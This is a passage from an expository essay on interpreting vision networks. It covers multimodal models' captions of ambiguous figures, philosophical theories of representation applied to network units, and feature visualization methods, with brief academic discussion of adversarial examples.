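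The method worked less well on photographs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, the averages did not resemble the categories. Borji and Lin also tried a million random images on networks trained on ImageNet, including GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet put every image into the same category out of 1,000, so there were no differences between categories to compare. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, much smaller than those it was trained on, so the method might work better with larger images. Still, random images are of little use if they rarely contain anything a unit responds to.

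Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with a meaningful picture and randomly hiding parts of it. Schyns and colleagues describe an experiment with a painting that people can see either as two nuns or as a bust of the philosopher Voltaire. On each trial, participants saw a random selection of its pixels, at various levels of detail, and answered "nuns", "Voltaire" or "don't know". The answer "nuns" depended on fine details in the nuns' faces, while "Voltaire" depended on a coarser pattern that formed his face.

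The researchers also recorded brain activity. Early visual areas responded strongly to parts of the painting that made no difference to the answer, but this activity faded about 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The parts that did matter were combined in the right fusiform gyrus at around 200 milliseconds. The brain can therefore respond strongly to part of an image that does not affect what the person reports.

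### AI models and ambiguous figures

Researchers have recently shown ambiguous figures to multimodal AI models, which take an image and a written prompt and reply in text. In the LLaVA family of models, an image network called CLIP divides the picture into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A language model then takes these numbers and the prompt as input.

Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, collected 3,320 captions of 83 ambiguous images from LLaVA-1.6. When asked what was in the image, the model clearly favoured one reading for 38 of them. For ten others it almost always mentioned neither reading, describing a Necker cube, for example, as a wireframe drawing of a cube. When Agate asked it to choose between two readings, it did so for all ten. Agate concludes that the model had information about the readings all along. But for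 the three Necker cubes its answers split about evenly, which could also result from guessing.

Agate then looked for both readings inside CLIP. He trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations and, for each reading, chose 15 features that distinguished unambiguous pictures of it from pictures of the alternative. For the duck-rabbit, for example, he had 15 duck features and 15 rabbit features. He counted both readings as active if an image activated both groups above a threshold, which 50 of 69 images (72%) did.

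The 72% looks less impressive given how Agate set the threshold. For the duck features, the threshold was their median activation on pictures of rabbits, so about half of those pictures exceed it. Nearly all of that half would also exceed the threshold for the rabbit features, because Agate chose those features to respond more to rabbits than to ducks. About half of the pictures that show only a rabbit would therefore count as activating both readings, so the 72% should be compared with roughly 50%.

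| Figure | Images | Both readings active | Expected if half pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Necker cube | 14 | 13 | 7 |
| Young/old woman | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Hidden face | 15 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Face/vase | 16 | 7 | 8 |
| Schröder stairs | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 69 | 50 | 34.5 |

Across all the images, more still passed than you would expect if each had a 50% chance. But the excess comes almost entirely from the first three figures, where 32 of 34 images activated both readings. For the other three, 18 of 35 did, about what unambiguous pictures would produce. The images are also not fully independent, since several are versions of the same drawing. And the unambiguous ducks and rabbits appeared in ponds and fields, while the classic duck-rabbit is a bare drawing, so differences in style may have affected the activations.

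Agate also tried to change the captions by strengthening one reading's features inside CLIP, a technique called steering. Without steering, LLaVA described 11 of the 12 duck-rabbits as ducks. With the rabbit features strengthened, it described four as rabbits. For the young/old woman, steering never produced a caption that clearly described her as young or old, although it changed how the captions described hair and hats.

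Agate proposes that CLIP represents both readings and the language model selects one. However, the features he chose for the young/old woman may represent hairstyles and clothing more than age, so strengthening them would probably not change whether the caption describes a young or an old woman. He also did not test randomly chosen features, so it is unclear whether the duck-rabbit captions changed because of the rabbit features in particular. As he notes, the results come from one model and one sparse autoencoder.

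A few months later, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) published a study with better controls, *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* They tested five LLaVA models on the duck-rabbit, on pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side, and on 50 new images designed to look like a different animal when rotated. The models could not have memorized the new images. Hints in the prompt, such as "It's Easter", made the corresponding reading of an ambiguous image more likely. The same hints had almost no effect on a picture that clearly showed the other animal, so the models were not just repeating the hint.

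The models usually named only one animal in an ambiguous image. Even at the most ambiguous angles, LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned only about 10% probability to answers that named more than one. For the side-by-side pictures that probability was at least 98%, so the model could list two animals. All five models also tended to say that an ambiguous image contained one object and that a side-by-side picture contained two.

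Takatsuki and colleagues also found that, inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, the representations of some image patches favoured the word "bird" and others favoured "rabbit". Removing the patches that favoured one word reduced that word's probability to nearly zero. This is stronger evidence than Agate's that both readings are available within a model, because it shows that the internal differences affect the answer.

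The models' reports thus resemble exclusivity, the first mark of multistable perception. The experiments did not test inevitability or randomness, because the models processed a fixed image instead of watching it over time. Takatsuki and colleagues warn that different answers to repeated questions would not be perceptual switching, and that the similarities are not evidence of conscious experience. Four models from outside the LLaVA family gave broadly similar answers, but all nine models tested are fairly small, so the strongest current models may behave differently.

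In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) compared people with eight image classifiers. They used an image generator to make 300 pictures from mixtures of its representations of "a duck" and "a rabbit", with the rabbit's share ranging from 30% to 70%. For each person and classifier, they estimated the rabbit's share at which the answers "duck" and "rabbit" were equally likely, and how sharply the answers changed around that point.

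People's boundary between "duck" and "rabbit" was closer to an even mixture than the classifiers' boundary. The classifiers tended to answer "rabbit" at a lower rabbit share, and most switched between answers more sharply. This does not mean that people were more accurate, because an even mixture inside the generator may not be an equally good picture of both animals. Hu and colleagues also counted only the classifiers' duck and rabbit scores, so a picture that a classifier scored as 2% rabbit, 1% duck and 97% other things would count as a 67% probability of "rabbit". They note that their experiments did not measure the classifiers' internal representations.

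### Applying these designs to a single unit

If a unit's visualization looks like a face, researchers could adapt the experiment by Susilo and colleagues to test whether the unit responds to faces or only to the arrangement of their features. Units with fixed weights don't have aftereffects, so researchers could instead raise and lower the eyes in pictures of faces, move the bar of a T by the same amounts, and compare the activations. If the activation changed in the same way for both, the unit would seem to respond to a general proportion. The visualization might look like a face in either case, since a face contains the T shape.

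Activation maximization could produce the same duck for two units that respond very differently to most pictures. A series of pictures that gradually changes from a rabbit to a duck can distinguish them. One unit might respond more and more strongly through the series, while the other might not respond until the picture is almost entirely duck. Randomly hiding parts of a duck could also show whether its bill is enough to activate a unit or whether the rest of the head has to be there.

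These experiments can give a much more accurate description of what activates a unit, but they don't show when its response is a mistake. The people who reported an S in white noise were wrong because there was no S. A unit in the middle of a network makes no such report, so it remains open whether responding to the spoon that resembled dog fur was a mistake.

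## Theories of what makes a state represent something

Representation allows for error, whereas a response is not correct or mistaken in itself. Ice responds to heat by melting, for example, and it cannot melt incorrectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a belief that today is sunny, which must be true on sunny days and false on others. A state misrepresents the world if it occurs when the world is not as the state represents it.

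### The disjunction problem

On the simplest theory of content, a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and believes it is a cat. Since a fox caused her belief, the theory implies that beliefs of this kind represent "a cat or a small fox", so Joan was right. The same reasoning makes every apparent mistake correct, because whatever caused it becomes part of what the state represents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because logicians call an "or" statement a disjunction.

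The problem also arises for parts of the brain. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) imagine that face-like objects such as electrical outlets produce the same activity as real faces in a brain area that specializes in faces. If what the activity represents depends only on the information it carries, it represents "a face or a face-like object". We can say that it misrepresents the outlet as a face only if we add another condition, such as that the area's task is to identify other people.

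Philosophers usually discuss the problem with the example of a frog, which darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Most of these are flies, but some are black specks with no food value. Whether the frog's visual state is mistaken depends on what it represents:

| If the state represents | A fly | An edible beetle | A drifting black speck |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
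| Frog food | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| A small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The frog snaps at all three, so its behaviour fits every row. Block's low-level features were hard to test because they are always present when people recognize a face. The frog is easy to test and we know the results, but we can't tell from them which row is right.

The causes of a state also form a chain. A dog reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and that pattern affects the brain. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that it is unclear whether the brain's state represents the dog, the light or the retinal pattern. For an image classifier, the chain runs from a dog to a photograph, to a grid of pixel values, and then through the layers of the network. A synthetic image supplies the pixel values without any dog. If a unit in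 the network represents a pattern of pixels, its response to the image may be correct, but if it represents dogs, the same response is a mistake.

### Optimal conditions and functions

Most theories of content try to solve the disjunction problem by limiting which causes of a state determine its content. Philosophers do not seem to have applied these theories to feature visualization yet, but each has implications for a unit's response to an image unlike any the network was trained on.

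According to Michael Tye's theory, a state S represents that P if, under optimal conditions, S occurs when and only when P is true, and occurs because P is true. If a state would track fish under optimal conditions but occurs in bad conditions when there are no fish, it misrepresents that there are fish. Macpherson quotes Tye's formula when she argues that such theories cannot distinguish squares from diamonds.

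Suppose a unit's activation exceeds some threshold for 95 of 100 photographs of dog fur, and also for five photographs of other things, including the spoon that resembled fur. Perhaps those five photographs were blurred, so conditions were not optimal and the responses could be mistakes. Or perhaps conditions were fine and the unit represents something broader than dog fur. It would be circular to conclude that conditions were bad because the unit responded to the wrong things, since we are trying to find out which things are wrong.

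For a network trained on photographs, optimal conditions presumably involve photographs. Its responses to synthetic images would then not help determine what its units represent, though they could still be evidence of it. Similarly, you can learn that a thermostat responds to heat by holding a match to it, even though the match makes it misread the room's temperature. But Tye's formula doesn't specify the optimal conditions for an artificial network. If they included every possible grid of pixel values, responses to synthetic images would help determine what the units represent.

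On Fred Dretske's theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state indicates that something is the case only if it is, so indication cannot be wrong. But a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so, just as a heart can fail to pump blood.

His best-known example concerns ocean bacteria that oxygen kills. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, down to mud with little oxygen. If you hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. In that case the magnets misrepresent only if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked correctly.

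The bar magnet shows that the bacteria steer by magnetism, which would be hard to learn by watching them in the ocean, but it doesn't show what their internal magnets have the function of indicating. Similarly, a synthetic image of fur could show that a unit responds to a certain texture without establishing whether the unit's function is to indicate that texture or dogs.

Many philosophers who explain functions by natural selection accept that learning can also create them. Training adjusts a unit's weights because the adjustments improve the network's answers on the training photographs, so training could plausibly give the unit a function. The synthetic image was made after training, so it had no influence on those weights.

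Dretske also once suggested that only a creature that can learn any number of new ways to detect something can represent the thing itself, not just signs of it. A network whose weights no longer change would seem to fail this test. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he later appears to have dropped the requirement, which would also have excluded innate perception.

### How the rest of the system uses a state

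Ruth Millikan's theory focuses on the "consumers" of a state, the parts of a system that respond to it. In her example, a beaver slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive when they hear the splash. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger and otherwise wasted energy, so the splash represents danger. It could still represent danger if most splashes were false alarms, as long as enough were accurate to make diving worthwhile.

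Snapping at something helps a frog if the thing is food. On Millikan's theory, the state that triggers the snap therefore represents frog food, and snapping at a black speck that isn't food is a mistake.

The consumers of a unit's activation are the later layers of the network. Suppose a unit raises the scores for dog breeds, and during training this improved the network's answers when the photograph contained a dog. The unit might then represent dogs even if its visualization shows only fur. To find out, a researcher would need to study where the unit's output goes as well as what activates it.

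A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski shows how much a state's content could differ from its preferred stimulus. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the rising sun or some red flowers. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Activation maximization on this brain state would produce something red, but on Millikan's theory the state represents the absence of snorf.

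Pietroski thinks this is implausible, because the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. Millikan accepts the result and replies that a state can represent properties that don't cause it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise couldn't think of something as food, because being nutritious is invisible.

Karen Neander's theory gives the opposite answer about the kimu. She holds that a perceptual state represents what the system has the function of responding to, and selection can only favour a sensitivity that the system has. A frog's visual system isn't sensitive to nutritional value, so its state represents something small, dark and moving. The kimu's state likewise represents red. If training can play the role of natural selection, visualizations are more useful on Neander's theory than on Millikan's, because they can help show which visible properties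 a unit is sensitive to. But a unit may also be sensitive to patterns that made no difference during training, and on her theory it would not represent those.

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) developed a theory that applies more readily to artificial systems. It starts with tasks that a system performs reliably across a range of inputs and circumstances, and that natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilized. A part of the system can represent something in the environment if it correlates with that thing and the correlation helps to explain how the system succeeds at the task. For a unit in an image classifier, the relevant correlation is the one that helps the network label photographs. The unit's response to a synthetic image could help researchers discover this correlation, but is not part of it.

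All these theories except Tye's make content depend on a system's history. Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment tests this idea. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact physical duplicate of a person. On the usual versions of Dretske's and Millikan's theories, Swampman has no beliefs about anything, since none of his states has a function. Landau and Keren explain that Shea accepts this conclusion for Swampman when he first appears, but thinks Swampman's states can acquire content as he learns from successes and failures.

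A random number generator could, by chance, produce exactly the same weights as Inception-V1. Every visualization of the two networks would then be identical. But on a historical theory, what a unit represents depends on how it came about, so only the trained network's units would represent anything. The units in an ordinary copy of the trained network could still represent things, because the copy's weights come from training. A visualization depends only on the weights and the search procedure, so if a historical theory is right, it cannot by itself determine what a unit represents.

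### Counting every response

You could avoid these questions about history by saying that a unit represents everything it is disposed to respond to, whether or not it ever receives such an input. A visualization would then show something the unit represents, and an image that drives the unit to its maximum might even be the best example of what it represents.

But this brings back the disjunction problem. If a unit represents everything that pushes its activation above 5, it represents the spoon, the noise patterns that an unconstrained search finds, and adversarial examples, which are images altered to mislead the network. The full list would be "dog fur or certain spoons or this noise or that noise", and so on through a vast number of images that nobody will ever make. That could accurately describe the unit's sensitivity, but it leaves no room for misrepresentation, because an input that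 produces 6 can't be a mistake.

In practice, a regularizer excludes many of these images by keeping the search closer to the statistics of photographs, so it acts as a rough substitute for a theory of normal conditions.

### When an exaggerated stimulus reveals a cue

Biologists have learned a great deal from stimuli that animals never encounter in nature. Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on their parent's bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. When Niko Tinbergen showed chicks model heads that differed in only a few respects, the colour of the spot and its contrast with the bill affected how often the chicks pecked, but the colour of the head made little difference. A thin red rod with white bands near its tip attracted more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an exaggerated object a supernormal stimulus.

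The rod shows what the chicks respond to, even though it doesn't look much like a gull. We can trust it because experiments with model heads pointed to the same cues, including red and strong contrast. The rod exaggerates a feature of real bills, and changing that feature on an ordinary-looking head also changes the response.

The chicks must also process the rod and the bill in the same way. Baker and colleagues make this point about studies in which frogs reportedly hunted cardboard cutouts just as they hunted worms. This behavior suggests that frogs use only features that the cutouts and worms share, such as their general shape and movement, unless the cutouts engage a different mechanism from the one that frogs use for worms.

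Researchers can infer an ordinary cue from an exaggerated stimulus if the cue also affects responses to ordinary stimuli through the same mechanism. If a visualization shows fur, for example, they could test whether removing the fur texture from photographs of dogs lowers the activation and adding it to photographs of other objects raises it. They would also need to check that the same units in earlier layers produce the responses to both the photographs and the visualization.

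Such checks matter more for visualizations than for Tinbergen's models. Tinbergen chose a few features and varied them, so it was fairly clear what each model had in common with a gull. Activation maximization can change all 150,528 colour values in an Inception-V1 input image. A person may notice fur in the result, while the unit's activation depends mainly on something else.

Even a sound inference identifies only the cue that triggers a response, not what the underlying state represents. Gull chicks respond to red and contrast, but Tinbergen's experiments don't settle whether they represent a red spot, a parent or a source of food. The frog's behaviour likewise doesn't settle what the frog represents.

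### Tests for neural networks

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns ideas from these theories into tests for neural networks. Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. She presents these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition, because philosophers disagree about the details.

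One of Harding's examples is the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". Suppose a language model wrongly classifies it as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, we need to know what it would mean for the model to represent a word as a verb. On Harding's account, an activation pattern is incorrect if it leads later parts of the network to process the word as a verb when it isn't one.

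Harding writes about language models, but her criteria also suit a unit that might represent dog fur. Researchers could first check whether the unit's activation predicts dog fur across ordinary photographs. To test whether the network uses this information, they could remove it from the activation and see whether the network gets worse at recognizing dogs. Finally, they could show the network a photograph of a spoon while setting the unit to the activation that dog fur normally produces. If the scores for dogs go up, the later layers are using the activation as a sign of a dog, which is incorrect in this case.

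A high activation for a synthetic image satisfies none of these criteria on its own. It doesn't show that the unit carries information about fur in photographs, or that the network uses that information. But once there is evidence for both, the response to the synthetic image could count as a misrepresentation. Harding notes that a network can misrepresent when its inputs differ from the usual ones, even if nothing inside it has gone wrong. She adds that some philosophers, including Neander, would usually not call this misrepresentation.

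*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to a network that almost perfectly implements a simple circuit for deciding whether two inputs are the same. When the network wrongly treats two different inputs as the same, it is natural to say that part of it misrepresents them. This example is relatively easy because the circuit specifies the right answer. Units in the middle of an image classifier rarely have such a specification.

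*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation need not include the third criterion, the possibility of misrepresentation, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about what a system represents less general. This is less of a problem for Inception-V1, which has only one task, than for a language model that people use for thousands.

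*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) explains why researchers who study networks' internals need a theory of content. It notes that "feature" sometimes means a part of the network, such as a neuron, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. The name "feature visualization" has the same ambiguity. The procedure takes a vehicle and finds an input that activates it. The resulting picture doesn't necessarily show the content, though it's easy to assume that it does.

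The ambiguity might remain even if many networks produced similar pictures. Landau and Keren discuss a related proposal, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models organize information in increasingly similar ways because they are all approximating the same reality. The evidence is that when one model treats two inputs as similar, other models tend to do so too. Landau and Keren reply that this doesn't determine what the models' states represent. Finding two frogs that snap at exactly the same things doesn't help us decide whether their states represent "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing". They also cite later work by Gröger and colleagues, in which many of the reported similarities disappeared after the researchers controlled for the greater number of chance matches in larger models.

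Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tries to measure ambiguity directly as H(I|R), the uncertainty about the interpretation I that remains when you know the representation R. A neuron that could equally well stand for any of ten digits has an ambiguity of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the ambiguity falls to zero if only one digit is possible.

Lässig trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, shuffled their ten output neurons, and tried to work out which digit each neuron stood for, using only how closely each neuron's incoming weights resembled those of the others. Lässig tried all 3,628,800 possible orders, comparing these similarities with the averages from five networks whose neurons had known labels. For networks trained with dropout, a method that switches off random neurons during training, the best match identified every neuron correctly.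 For networks trained without dropout, it identified 38%, compared with 10% for guessing. Both kinds of network were about equally good at recognizing digits.

These results show that the relations between neurons can contain a lot of information about what each neuron represents. But Lässig's conclusion that the relations alone completely determine the content is too strong. The comparison networks supplied the labels, and the method chose only among ten digits. It would label a neuron "7" whether the neuron represented the digit seven or a horizontal stroke above a slanting one, because the strokes were not on the list. For a unit in the middle of a network, there is no existing list of labels to choose from.

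### Content as a useful description

There may be no fact about which content is correct. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan argues that a scientific theory of the mind describes causal processes, and that talk of content is a "gloss", an informal description that researchers add because it is useful. For example, it lets them classify some responses as accurate and others as mistakes. In a reply to a reader, she says a researcher could take the frog's state to mean "fly" when studying the frog's place in its environment, "food" when explaining how it survives, and "small dark moving thing" when explaining how its prey-catching mechanism works.

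The reader objected that calling something a prey-catching mechanism already interprets it, so the causal theory is less neutral than Egan suggests. Egan replied that researchers can use content to describe what they want to explain without using it in the explanation.

Egan still thinks the vehicles are real, even though she treats their content as only a gloss. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call these two views "uneasy bedfellows". A vehicle is something that carries content, so it isn't obvious what makes a state a vehicle if its content is only a gloss. Egan has also argued that Shea's theory contains a pragmatic element he doesn't recognize and leaves content with nothing to explain. Shea has published a reply to both criticisms.

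On Egan's view, whether the response to the spoon was a mistake depends on what a researcher is trying to explain. If the network labels the spoon as a dog, it may be useful to say that the unit misrepresented the spoon as fur. For someone studying how the unit computes its activation from the layer below, "brownish texture" may be a better description, and by that description the response was correct. But neither description is useful if it fails to predict how the unit responds to ordinary photographs, even if it fits the visualization.

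## Effects of changing the optimization procedure

The same unit can produce a picture of fur or a field of coloured static, depending on how a researcher sets up the search. Without a regularizer, the result is usually static. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a search on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of an early convolutional network, started from random noise and ended in a different kind of noise. The result was unrecognizable to a person, but the network classified it as a bell pepper.

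Most of this static is high-frequency, meaning that colour or brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. According to *Feature Visualization*, a long enough search also tends to produce some of what the unit detects in photographs, but the static dominates the image. Adjusting the step size does not remove the static.

### Where the static comes from

Nobody fully understands why these patterns form, but *Feature Visualization* attributes them partly to two common operations in convolutional networks. One is strided convolution, in which a filter moves across the image more than one pixel at a time. If a filter three pixels wide moves along a row in steps of two, it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each contribute to two outputs, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 contribute to only one, so the gradient tends to be larger at every other pixel. In two dimensions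 this creates a checkerboard, which the search adds to the image at every step. The other is pooling, which often keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations, so the gradient is zero for the rest.

The checkerboard is not an error in the gradient. The unit really is more sensitive to some pixels than to their neighbours.

The number of pixels also matters. Suppose a unit's activation is a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in an Inception-V1 input, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, in no visible pattern. If the colour values range from 0 to 1, nobody would notice a change of 0.01 in every value. But if each change has the same sign as its weight, the activation rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move it by only about 0.04. Real networks are not linear, but *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper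 Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) explains that they are close enough to linear, for inputs unlike their training images, that small changes can accumulate through many layers.

Adversarial examples depend on the same sensitivity. Activation maximization can easily produce one if it starts from a photograph and allows only tiny changes. Buckner describes a famous case in which researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda, and a network then classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

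### Regularizers from weak to strong

The weakest common remedy is to penalize fine detail. The total variation penalty, for example, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly at each step has a similar effect. Both reduce the static, but they also discourage sharp edges, which many units respond to. The picture for a unit that responds to fine mesh might therefore show soft blobs.

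Another remedy is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before each step. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The search then looks for an image that activates the unit on average across these transformations:

x* = argmax over x of [ average of f(τ(x)) over random transformations τ ]

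Applying random transformations during optimization removes patterns that work only in one exact position. Suppose a checkerboard produces an activation of 10, but −10 if it moves by one pixel. Its average over random shifts is about zero, so a curve that produces 6 in either position is a better solution. Random transformations probably also favour repetitive textures, which look much the same after a shift, and they would hide any sensitivity a unit had to exact position.

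Researchers still use these remedies. *SALVE* combines random transformations with total variation and a penalty on large pixel values. *Probing the Probes* (2025) visualizes combinations of units that stand for concepts such as "pool table". It reports that a search without such measures often produces high-frequency artefacts, and it adopts the 2017 transformations.

Hand-designed remedies mostly affect small patches of the image. Nguyen and colleagues observe that a visualization for "bell pepper" may contain scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole vegetable. The network may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin, but a search that changes each pixel separately also has difficulty producing a coherent object. The scattered pieces therefore do not show that the network fails to respond to whole peppers.

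A trained image generator makes whole objects much easier to produce. In a method from 2016 that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a generator G turns a code h, a list of 4,096 numbers, into an image. The search changes the code instead of the pixels:

h* = argmax over h of [ f(G(h)) − λR(h) ]

The search can reach only images the generator can produce, which excludes most static. But the generator was trained on photographs, so it may add things that make no difference to the unit. If a unit responds only to the stalk of a pepper, the generator might add the rest of the pepper because the two appeared together in its training photographs. Optimization was supposed to avoid such coincidences, but a strong generator can bring them back. Comparing results from two generators can reveal some of this influence, as neuroscientists have done for neurons in the brain.

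Real photographs, at the far end of the scale, contain nothing produced by optimization, but they do contain coincidences, such as the branch under the bird. They can also show too much to be informative. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that features in early layers often respond to only a few small patches of a photograph, and sometimes to just one, so it displays those patches instead of the whole image.

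### The Fourier parameterization

Researchers can also reduce the static without excluding any image. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves of light and dark, each with a frequency, a direction, a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). The waves describe the image as completely as the pixel values do.

For most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*, the search changed the waves instead of the pixels:

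x = F⁻¹(w · z)

Here z contains the numbers that the search changes, w multiplies each by a scale factor, and F⁻¹ turns the resulting waves into an image. The scale factors are larger for low frequencies, which are much stronger than high frequencies in photographs.

Describing images with waves instead of pixels changes the direction of each step in the search, and therefore which local maximum the search approaches. The maxima themselves stay the same. An image is a local maximum if every slightly different image produces a lower activation, and this doesn't depend on how the images are described.

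If strengthening one high-frequency wave raises the activation three times as fast as strengthening one low-frequency wave, an ordinary step changes the high-frequency wave three times as much, and the search moves towards static. Scaling the low-frequency wave by 3 and the high-frequency wave by 1 reverses this. Each factor applies twice, once in the gradient and once when z is turned back into an image, so the low-frequency wave changes by 9 for every 3 that the high-frequency wave does. The search might then reach a smooth pattern instead, though the static would still be a maximum of the activation, and possibly a higher one.

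Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were unsure whether preconditioning mainly speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. In ordinary searches, activations kept rising as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that these searches are slow and might eventually reach the same result. But preconditioning seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even when they turned off every other regularizer. If a search stops before it has finished, the picture also depends on when it stopped.

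### Magnitude-constrained optimization

The 2017 method worked well on Inception-V1 but not on many later networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, report that it fails on modern designs no matter how many transformations they add. When they used it on a vision transformer, the images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs, which they did not see with older networks such as VGG.

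Their alternative, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average across ImageNet photographs and searches only over the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

MACO keeps the magnitudes r constant while the search changes the phases φ. Fel and colleagues did this because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognize objects mainly from phase. Unlike the Fourier parameterization, MACO rules out most images, including those with unusually strong high frequencies. It needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

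To compare the methods, Fel and colleagues made images for 500 ImageNet categories and ran six other classifiers on them. For images made with a transformer called FlexiViT, these classifiers assigned the intended category to 64% to 96% of the MACO images, compared with 25% to 61% for the 2017 method. They also asked 174 people to predict which of two partly covered photographs would produce a higher score for a category. People who had seen MACO images did better than those who had seen images from the 2017 method. The 2017 group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no visualizations.

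Cropping and added noise made the images look more like photographs but activate the network less strongly. The average score for the target category on FlexiViT was about 5 with cropping and noise, and 11.7 without them.

MACO also gives every image the same mix of coarse and fine detail, whether the unit responds to clear sky or to chain mail. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative visualization may sometimes need to have different frequencies from natural images.

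Later researchers have used MACO with sparse autoencoders. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* takes the six units that contributed most to a classifier's decision about a photograph and makes an image that activates all of them. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, gave the new image the original label 92% of the time. A vision transformer did so only 11% of the time, but 99% of the time when the researchers used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of units. So natural frequencies alone were not enough for the transformer, and the result also depended on what the researchers chose to visualize.

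### Separating the network from the prior

With a weak regularizer, people can't interpret the picture. With a strong one, they can't easily tell how much of it came from the network. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this problem in terms of probability. An image that maximizes f(x) − λR(x) also maximizes

exp(f(x)) × exp(−λR(x))

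The second factor has the form of an image prior, which assigns higher probability to images with a low penalty, regardless of what the unit responds to. Even a simple smoothness penalty therefore amounts to an assumption about what images look like.

Zhou and colleagues add that the single most probable image may be very untypical. Imagine a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but you would almost never see it, because typical sequences have about 60. Their own method, EnergyDPS, therefore tries to draw typical images instead of finding the maximum. It uses a diffusion model, a generator that gradually turns noise into a picture, and steers each step towards a higher activation. The aim is to produce each image x with a probability proportional to

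p(x) × exp(βf(x))

where p(x) is the generator's own probability for the image. If β is zero, the unit has no influence, and a larger β makes strongly activating images more likely.

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 sparse features of DINOv3, an image network from 2025. Four people rated how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a common theme, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92, at similar activations. However, a good generator could make a set of pictures look coherent whether or not the theme predicts what activates the feature in photographs. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a prior based on natural images may miss unnatural patterns that the network relies on.

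Researchers can check individual parts of a picture. If a visualization shows a dog wearing a collar, they can paint over the collar and measure the activation again. If the activation barely changes, the collar probably came from the generator. A clean-looking picture might also contain faint static that accounts for much of the activation. Blurring the picture slightly would help reveal this, since blurring removes the effect of static but should preserve that of a broad shape.

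### Whether networks use imperceptible patterns

Removing static is harmless if the static plays no part in how the network processes photographs. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks use patterns that people can't see. The paper defines a feature as any number g(x) that can be computed from an image x. In a task with two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · g(x) is above zero, and robust if that average stays above zero even after the most damaging small change to every image.

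For example, a feature might average 0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats, so the average of y · g(x) is 0.5. If imperceptible changes to an image can move the feature by 2 in either direction, an attacker can lower that average to −1.5. The feature is useful for ordinary photographs but not robust.

To find out whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. Train a network on ordinary labelled photographs.
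2. Alter each photograph imperceptibly until the network puts it in another category, for example until it classifies a dog as a cat.
3. Change the photograph's label to the new category.
4. Train a second network on the altered photographs alone, and test it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

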